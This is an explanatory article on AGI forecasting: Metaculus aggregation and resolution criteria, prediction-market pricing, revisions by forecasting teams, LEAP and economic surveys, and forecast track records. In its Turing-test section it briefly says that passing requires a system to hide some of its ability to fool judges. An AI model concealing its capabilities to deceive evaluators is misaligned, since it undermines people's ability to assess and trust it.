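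Metaculus combines its users' latest forecasts into a community prediction, which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a yes-or-no question, this is the weighted median of their probabilities. On a date question, each user enters a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus then averages the weighted curves and reports the date at which the average reaches a cumulative probability of 50%.

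The weighting is steep. Metaculus's formula ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the $n$th one a weight of

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 or so forecasts have half the total weight and the newest 186 have nine tenths, so most of the 1,800 people hardly affect the current date. Giving recent forecasts more weight makes sense because a forecast made in 2021 and never updated doesn't reflect ChatGPT or anything since. But the date can then move just because a different few dozen people have entered forecasts.

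According to Metaculus, a more elaborate combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to users with better records and makes the result more extreme. The AGI dates that people quote are community predictions, which aren't weighted by users' records.

### What would settle the two AGI questions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about "general" AI. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria. One of these is a Turing test, in which judges talk with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which.

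| Question | Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Open |
| | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to see what a pronoun refers to | Within leading models' ability |
| | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score within reach, training limit doubtful |
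| | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Open for a single general system |
| General AI | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine | Open |
| | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | Open |
| | Average 90% on a broad benchmark of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Average within leading models' ability |
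| | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Within leading models' ability |

Not all the remaining requirements measure intelligence. A model that has read much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could get every question right and still fail because of the limit on SAT exams in its training data. The Turing tests are hard for a better reason, because a judge, unlike a fixed benchmark, can look for whatever the latest model does badly. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) points out that the Loebner Silver Prize is the only one of the four weak requirements with an opponent. A judge can also spot a machine because it knows too much or answers too fast, so passing requires a system to hide some of its ability.

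Some people doubt that meeting the requirements would amount to AGI, since a company could train one model on exactly these tasks without making it good at much else. It's also unclear how many users read the fine print before entering a date. The average may therefore mix forecasts for the listed tasks, including the model car, with forecasts for users' own ideas of AGI.

The general AI question can resolve through a public demonstration. Although the question is carefully specified, it can also resolve through a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author selects.

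### How the date has moved

According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away, around 2070. Later copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) show much nearer dates, but the dates did not move steadily closer.

| Date of the forecast | Forecasters | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | 1,499 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
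| About August 2025 | 1,741 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| End of October 2025 | About 1,800 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| March 15, 2026 | About 1,800 | – | September 2032 | – |

Longterm Wiki stored the March copy of the Metaculus page, and the August row comes from a later copy of the same page. The October row comes from the page for the easier question (Anthony, 2020), which also displayed the date for general AI.

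In roughly eight months of 2025, the median moved more than three years later. The gap between the quartiles grew from about eleven and a half years to nearly seventeen, so the crowd also became less sure of the date. Users may have found that year's progress disappointing or paid more attention to the robot. Because recent forecasts count for more, a change in who visited the page could also have contributed. The published figures don't separate these causes. The March 2026 date predates the burst of much shorter forecasts that other groups published that November.

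"The Metaculus date for AGI" can refer to forecasts from different questions. In about July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of May 2, 2027, five years before the date for general AI. At some earlier point, the weak question's median was October 18, 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. Missing that date is weak evidence about the crowd's skill, because a median forecast gives even odds that the event will happen later.

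### Contracts that pay out on AGI

Prediction markets use prices instead of Metaculus's points. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* says "Metaculus is not a prediction market" and contrasts the site with Kalshi, where people trade for real money. On Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, the typical AGI contract pays a dollar if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has achieved AGI. Manifold uses play money and lets any user write a contract, so it has more varied questions and looser rules.

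Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its resolution criteria. It had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036, which is a mean and so doesn't necessarily contradict Metaculus's earlier median. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* cited a combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

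Even if traders had excellent information about AGI, the price of a long contract wouldn't equal its probability, because traders have to wait for their money. If a trader sees a chance $p$ of a dollar in $T$ years and could earn interest at a rate $r$ elsewhere, the contract is worth at most

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^{T}} .$$

At 4% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth about 68 cents now. A trader who thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by then should pay no more than about 41 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in ten years if AGI has arrived. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will underestimate the trader's forecast by about 19 percentage points.

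The price can also be too high. The same trader sees a 40% chance that AGI will not arrive, so the opposite contract is worth at most 27 cents to them. The two contracts together pay a dollar, so the opposite contract costs 27 cents only when the AGI contract costs 73. At any price between 41 and 73 cents, this trader does better by leaving the money in the bank, so a wrong price in that range can persist even if every well-informed trader agrees that it is wrong.

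A contract that pays as soon as AGI arrives is worth more. If arrival is equally likely at any moment in the ten years, the most our trader should pay rises from 41 to about 50 cents. If the market pays 4% interest on the money in open contracts, the trader can pay the full 60 cents. Interest doesn't solve another problem with betting on AGI. The winnings may be worth much less to a trader if AGI has already made them rich, and they are worth nothing if the trader hasn't survived.

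Markets rely on the best traders to correct mistaken prices, but these traders have the strongest reasons to avoid long contracts because they can earn more from short ones. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi by betting against prices its AI considered wrong. A trader who could count on making 20% a year from short contracts should pay at most 10 cents for a 60% chance of a dollar in ten years.

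When a market has few traders, its price may reflect only the opinion of the last person to trade. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that whatever system settles the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI. But only seven people had traded, and the market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

Vague rules of this kind can also drive away people who would otherwise bet. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 drew 268 traders and at one point had a price of 29%. Its rule required agreement by "industry experts". One user wanted to bet but would not accept that rule, because they considered people in the industry biased. Another bet against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system requirement, though the market's rule mentions neither.

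Contracts that settle on a company's announcement are clearer, but they measure the chance of an announcement rather than the chance of AGI. Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI has a 20% chance of building AGI by the deadline. The trader also thinks the company has a 50% chance of announcing AGI by then if it builds it, and a 10% chance if it does not. The chance of an announcement is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%, which is close to 20%, but nearly half of it comes from false announcements. A company may have commercial or legal reasons to announce early, late or never, and a trader can make money by understanding those reasons without knowing anything about AI progress.

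### Teams that publish their own dates

Some of the most widely quoted forecasts come from small teams rather than crowds. Their members discuss the evidence, build models and publish their reasoning, which most Metaculus users don't do. But because the teams are small, each forecast depends heavily on who is on the team.

Samotsvety is the closest of these teams to a conventional forecasting group. In 2023, it gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a group that watches for large-scale risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 in November 2026.

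The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach three milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when the company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and Lifland and colleagues say it could automate all white-collar work.

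On November 10, 2026, the team gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, again assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected advanced AI soonest, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median for SAR fell from about 2030 to 2027.

The main reason was a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

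| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

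The results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. The last method also assumes the estimate is correct. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. The team concluded that its model was wrong, but the measurement could also be too high. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

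Outsiders can't easily check the measurement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and that the company then redacted the most important evidence because it might help competitors.

The team has also moved its dates both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, then moved to 2028 in February, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By the end of 2025, his median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was late 2029. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in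 them. The November revision followed twelve weeks later.

Good forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and this team documents its changes unusually well. Still, anyone who made plans around its date at any point in those two years would soon have had to revise those plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

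### Who joins, and whom they read

Metaculus forecasters select themselves by deciding to join, to answer the AGI question, and to return and update their forecasts. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has more reason to do each of these things than someone who thinks it is a century away. Updating matters most, because Metaculus gives almost no weight to forecasters who don't return. The volunteers in Epoch AI's survey selected themselves in much the same way.

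Selecting people for their interest in AI probably biases a crowd toward earlier dates, but it is hard to tell by how much. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by mid-2045. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026 imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Some of that gap must come from the institute's stricter definition. Some may also come from knowledge, since people who follow AI closely are more likely both to use Metaculus and to have seen the evidence for rapid progress.

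In a prediction market, skeptics also have a reason to take part, because they can profit by betting against enthusiasts. Prices should therefore depend less on who participates than an average of opinions does. But this works only if skeptics are willing to wait for their money, and someone betting against AGI by 2035 has to wait until 2035.

Mother Jones calls the AI safety community a small world, and the small teams overlap so much that counting them separately would be a mistake. Lifland and Nuño Sempere, a founder of Sentinel, both helped found Samotsvety. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report. On November 6, the day after the report appeared, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, and she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. The AI Futures Project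 published its own revision four days later. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who also issued much more alarming forecasts that month.

Forecasters in AI-focused communities describe their views by reference to one another. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster said which of their medians were closer to Lifland's and which were closer to Kokotajlo's. After checking their own numbers, they withdrew part of the comparison and admitted that their views weren't very stable.

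Several revisions in one month, all prompted by the same partly redacted report, amount to little more than one piece of evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the revised dates are too early, another case of correlated errors. The forecasters may still be right, since sensible people who read the same alarming report should all change their minds, and comments from well-informed colleagues can catch mistakes.

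### Whether a forecasting crowd needs experts

A common objection to Metaculus is that its users aren't AI experts. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a version of this objection from someone used to financial markets, who complained that users can't bet more when they know more, so a person who has studied a subject for years counts no more than one who is making things up. On the AGI question, a newcomer's guess from this morning can even outweigh an expert's careful forecast from last year.

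The usual reply is that forecasting is a skill of its own. Metaculus scores its users in a way that rewards honest probabilities, and its regulars get practice that few AI researchers have. AI systems now get this practice too, and one won the site's seasonal tournament in September 2026. Using a median also limits careless users' influence, whereas a rich trader who is confident but wrong can move a market's price, at least for a while. In a comparison of yes-or-no questions that appeared on both sites, the Metaculus community prediction was on average more accurate than Manifold's prices, even though Manifold's traders can bet more when they feel surer.

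This reply is stronger for Metaculus as a whole than for its AGI date. A median gives less protection on a date question, where the site averages people's curves. The community prediction also gives no extra weight to users who have forecast well before. Users can learn from a wrong forecast about next month's election, but nobody has yet been scored on the date of general AI.

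## Panels that put the same questions to several groups

Metaculus users expect AGI about nine years sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the two groups answered different questions more than a year apart, so the gap doesn't show how far their views differ. When several groups answer the same question in the same weeks, differences in wording or news can't explain a gap between their answers.

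Groups' answers can also differ because organizers recruit each group differently, some groups work harder on their answers, or an economist and a programmer read the same words differently. Identical questionnaires can make groups look more alike than they are, since respondents who see the same background figures above a question may all start from those figures.

### How LEAP chooses and questions its panel

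The Forecasting Research Institute has run a survey of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly once a month since June 2025. The institute seeks experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, while AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain conferences. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute listed 4,013 people from four fields, and about 7% of them took part. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

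Experts earn up to $2,000 a year, with prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued written reasons. The median time spent on each survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. Some of the gap between superforecasters and the public may therefore come from differences in effort.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those the institute had set out to reach. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with an intended 18%. The institute weighted the answers to bring both groups close to their intended shares, and its main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for any differences between the lab employees who joined and their colleagues who did not.

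The public sample is less typical than its weighting by age, income and party suggests, because most of its members had already stuck with demanding research projects lasting several weeks.

### AGI and eight-hour tasks

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they will agree. The Forecasting Research Institute set the threshold for AGI at the 2025 performance of 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work, but its footnote mentions top human performance, so it is somewhat unclear which definition the panelists had in mind.

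| Median answer in Wave 8 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of managing eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI will manage by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

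If AGI arrives, the typical expert sees a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, not the spread of opinion on the panel, which could be much wider.

Dropping the assumption that AGI arrives this century multiplies each probability by 80%, giving a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% around 2057 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly.

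Multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't always give the median of the panelists' overall chances. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are 12%, 40% and about 86%. The median is 40%, which is also the product of the two medians, 80% and 50%. But if the second set of answers came in the order 50%, 90% and 20%, the overall chances would be 30%, 72% and 19%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying the medians works when the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely, so 2057 is probably a fair estimate.

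The software question used a measure from METR, which times human experts on tasks and finds the length of task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

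Experts expect AGI about twenty years after AI can do a day's programming, and superforecasters expect it about nineteen years after. Both groups expect most of the wait for AGI to come after the software milestone. One expert in an earlier wave explained this by saying that every job looks easy to people who don't do it.

### What nine months changed

In Wave 8, LEAP also repeated a question from Wave 1, held in the summer of 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

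Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because LEAP compared the same people's answers, the rise can't be due to new participants. Some individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Of the participants, 15% rose by more than one level, 11% fell by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer.

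The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Perhaps both groups responded to the same news and the superforecasters had further to move. Some panelists may also have moved toward the group, since LEAP publishes its results and panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's.

These answers don't show how expected AGI dates have changed, because someone can expect AI to matter more without expecting AGI sooner. The published highlights of the next two waves, which ended on June 10 and July 7, contain no new AGI date. The 2050 figure therefore predates the burst of shorter timelines in November 2026.

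In the first three waves, when superforecasters and experts disagreed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. For the two milestones in Wave 8, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts did. This may be a real change, or it may reflect which questions LEAP asked. Agreement between the groups isn't evidence that either is accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, but that experts had underestimated it too.

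### Capability and its economic effect

People who disagree about AI's effect on the economy may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate the two. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it.

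Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth overall and under each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. Respondents were judging which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best match. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized the handling of a LEAP question that asked for the same kind of judgment. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

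| Median forecast of annual U.S. growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The groups' overall growth forecasts are within half a percentage point of one another, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario differ by nearly two points. An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one growing 5.3% a year doubles in about 13. The overall forecasts are close partly because all the groups consider the rapid scenario unlikely.

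Such a survey can separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how much it would raise growth. Suppose two economists both expect 2.2% growth without rapid progress and 4% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 20%, their overall forecasts are 2.38% and 2.56%. If instead both give it a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%, their forecasts are about 2.3% and 3.0%. The gap is larger in the second case, even though the economists agree about AI capabilities.

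Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from this second source. They contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Economists who expected modest effects pointed to slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies.

The study separates disagreement about AI capability from disagreement about economic effects less cleanly for 2050 than for 2030, because its scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One respondent might imagine that AI improves little between 2030 and 2050, and another that it becomes vastly superhuman. They would then give different growth forecasts for the same scenario, and the analysis would count their disagreement about capability as one about economic effects. Even so, the study gives reason not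 to read an AGI date as an economic forecast, since someone who expects AGI in 2035 may still expect ordinary growth in 2040.

### Whether AI will do good

People can expect AI to be powerful without expecting it to be good. In LEAP's Wave 8, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. The public was also less likely than experts to think AI would make people better at difficult decisions (36.9% compared with 58.3%). But about two thirds of both groups thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

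The Pew Research Center found a much larger gap in 2024, when it asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults many of the same questions. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

Experts gave nearly the same answers in both surveys (56% in Pew's and 57.5% in LEAP's), but the public samples differed (17% and 42%). Opinion may have changed between 2024 and 2026, and the surveys may have offered different answer options. LEAP's volunteers, who take long online surveys for pay, are probably also more comfortable with technology than most Americans. Asking identical questions makes groups comparable only if each sample represents its group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* points out that Pew's questions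 have no measurable outcomes, so the answers can't be scored.

The experts are more optimistic than the public but also expect more harm, presumably because they expect more from AI overall. In Wave 9, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

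In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts' median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Yet in every scenario, most groups expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay nearly flat until 2040. Some forecasters wrote that wealth from AI would not be widely shared, or that people might lose their sense of purpose.

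Economists and the public also disagree about what governments should do. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for an AI economy, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee and 37.4% supported a universal basic income. The public favored all three policies.

### Most disagreement is inside the groups

A person's group is a poor predictor of their forecast, because the middle half of one group's answers usually covers a wider range than the gap between two groups' typical answers.

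| Forecast | Typical answers of two groups | Middle half of one group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI progress by 2030 is slow | Economists 38.6%, superforecasters 45.0% | AI experts: 16.5% to 60% |
| U.S. work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | Experts 18%, public 10% | Experts: 9% to 30% |
| U.S. ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Experts: 10% to 40% |
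| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 45% | Experts: 10% to 50% |

The first row comes from Karger and colleagues, and the rest come from LEAP's first three waves. The superforecasters were usually cautious, but not on the drug question.

Comparing the forecasts of randomly paired experts and members of the public also shows the overlap. Across LEAP's early questions about progress, the share of pairs in which the expert expected more progress was 16 percentage points higher than the share in which the member of the public did. Leaving ties aside, the expert expected more in about 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When experts are paired with superforecasters instead, the figure is about 55%.

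Profession matters even less. LEAP compared its four expert groups in pairs on every forecast about progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are skeptical and company employees are enthusiastic. But most of these groups had only about 70 people, so LEAP could easily have missed moderate differences.

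Experts also disagree with one another about as much as they doubt themselves. For questions on which panelists gave a range, LEAP fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. If person $i$'s distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined distribution is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

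The first term measures how unsure people are of their own forecasts, and the second measures how far apart the forecasts are. Among experts, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement for 51%. If discussion brought every expert to the same central forecast but left each as unsure as before, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would fall by only about 30%. Among the public, disagreement made up 63% of the total, so individual uncertainty was smaller relative to disagreement than it was among experts.

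### What people give as their reasons

LEAP's panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. Experts who predicted rapid progress mostly extended recent trends, and some expected AI to speed up its own development. Those who predicted slow progress pointed to shortages of energy and training data, or thought that today's methods were past their period of fastest improvement. Many of them interpreted the same facts differently. One expert thought that nothing since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another considered progress since then immense and expected highly autonomous systems.

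They also disagreed about whom to believe. Asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter 30% or less. The most common reason for a high number was a claim from Google DeepMind in January 2025 that it was close to solving one. Most of those who gave low numbers didn't mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. (OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, according to Live Science.)

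Panelists may not always have reached their numbers through the reasoning they gave. A panelist can choose a number by instinct and then look for a good argument, especially when there is a prize for good arguments. But the explanations show that people with opposite beliefs can make similar forecasts.

In Wave 4, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the growth of data centers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed the high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring in far more revenue without many more staff. Two panelists with these different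 views could give the same figure for 2030, but a year of strong profits should lead only the one who saw a bubble to reconsider.

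## Forecasts of AI progress checked against outcomes

Nobody can score forecasts of when AGI will arrive yet, but the same kinds of people have forecast test scores, company revenues and other outcomes that become known within a few years. The most elaborate of these exercises was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics.

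*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, let them debate, and asked everyone to forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and had incentives to be accurate and persuasive, so their forecasts are a good record of what careful people expected just before ChatGPT came out.

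By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

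| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

One unlikely outcome is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, but four look much worse. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were far from independent, because general improvements in language models raised scores on every test. If the four always came together, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest number in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four results may therefore amount to one big surprise for the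 superforecasters rather than four separate ones.

The experts may have done better partly because they heard sooner about Minerva, a model that raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% in mid-2022. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group produced MATH, compared the tournament's early and late forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 record would exceed 55%, but they raised their forecasts later.

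The tournament's participants overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI record could therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, although the AI and climate experts were probably mostly different people.

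### The median against a trend line

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

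Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, this is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The improvement is about what one would expect from the theory of averaging and from earlier experiments with many questions.

The institute also tested two rules that need no judgment, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but none of beating the trend rule.

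This is only limited evidence against AI forecasts. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for the MATH benchmark. Overall, dozens of hours of work by selected people, plus averaging, added little or nothing to what extending a trend line would have given. But because the comparison pools questions from every field, it doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the crowd on AI benchmarks alone.

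### Other contests, some with the same surprise

A year before the tournament, Steinhardt had paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results. On MATH, where the record had been 6.9%, the crowd expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, it expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tail of the crowd's distribution. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate distortions.

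Minerva's record MATH score of 50.3% came out on the day the question resolved. A day's delay would have made the crowd look much better, which is a reason not to judge forecasters on a single date. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, to predict MATH scores for 2026, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, four years early. The contest and the tournament's MATH question are partly the same test, because the Minerva result was the surprise in both.

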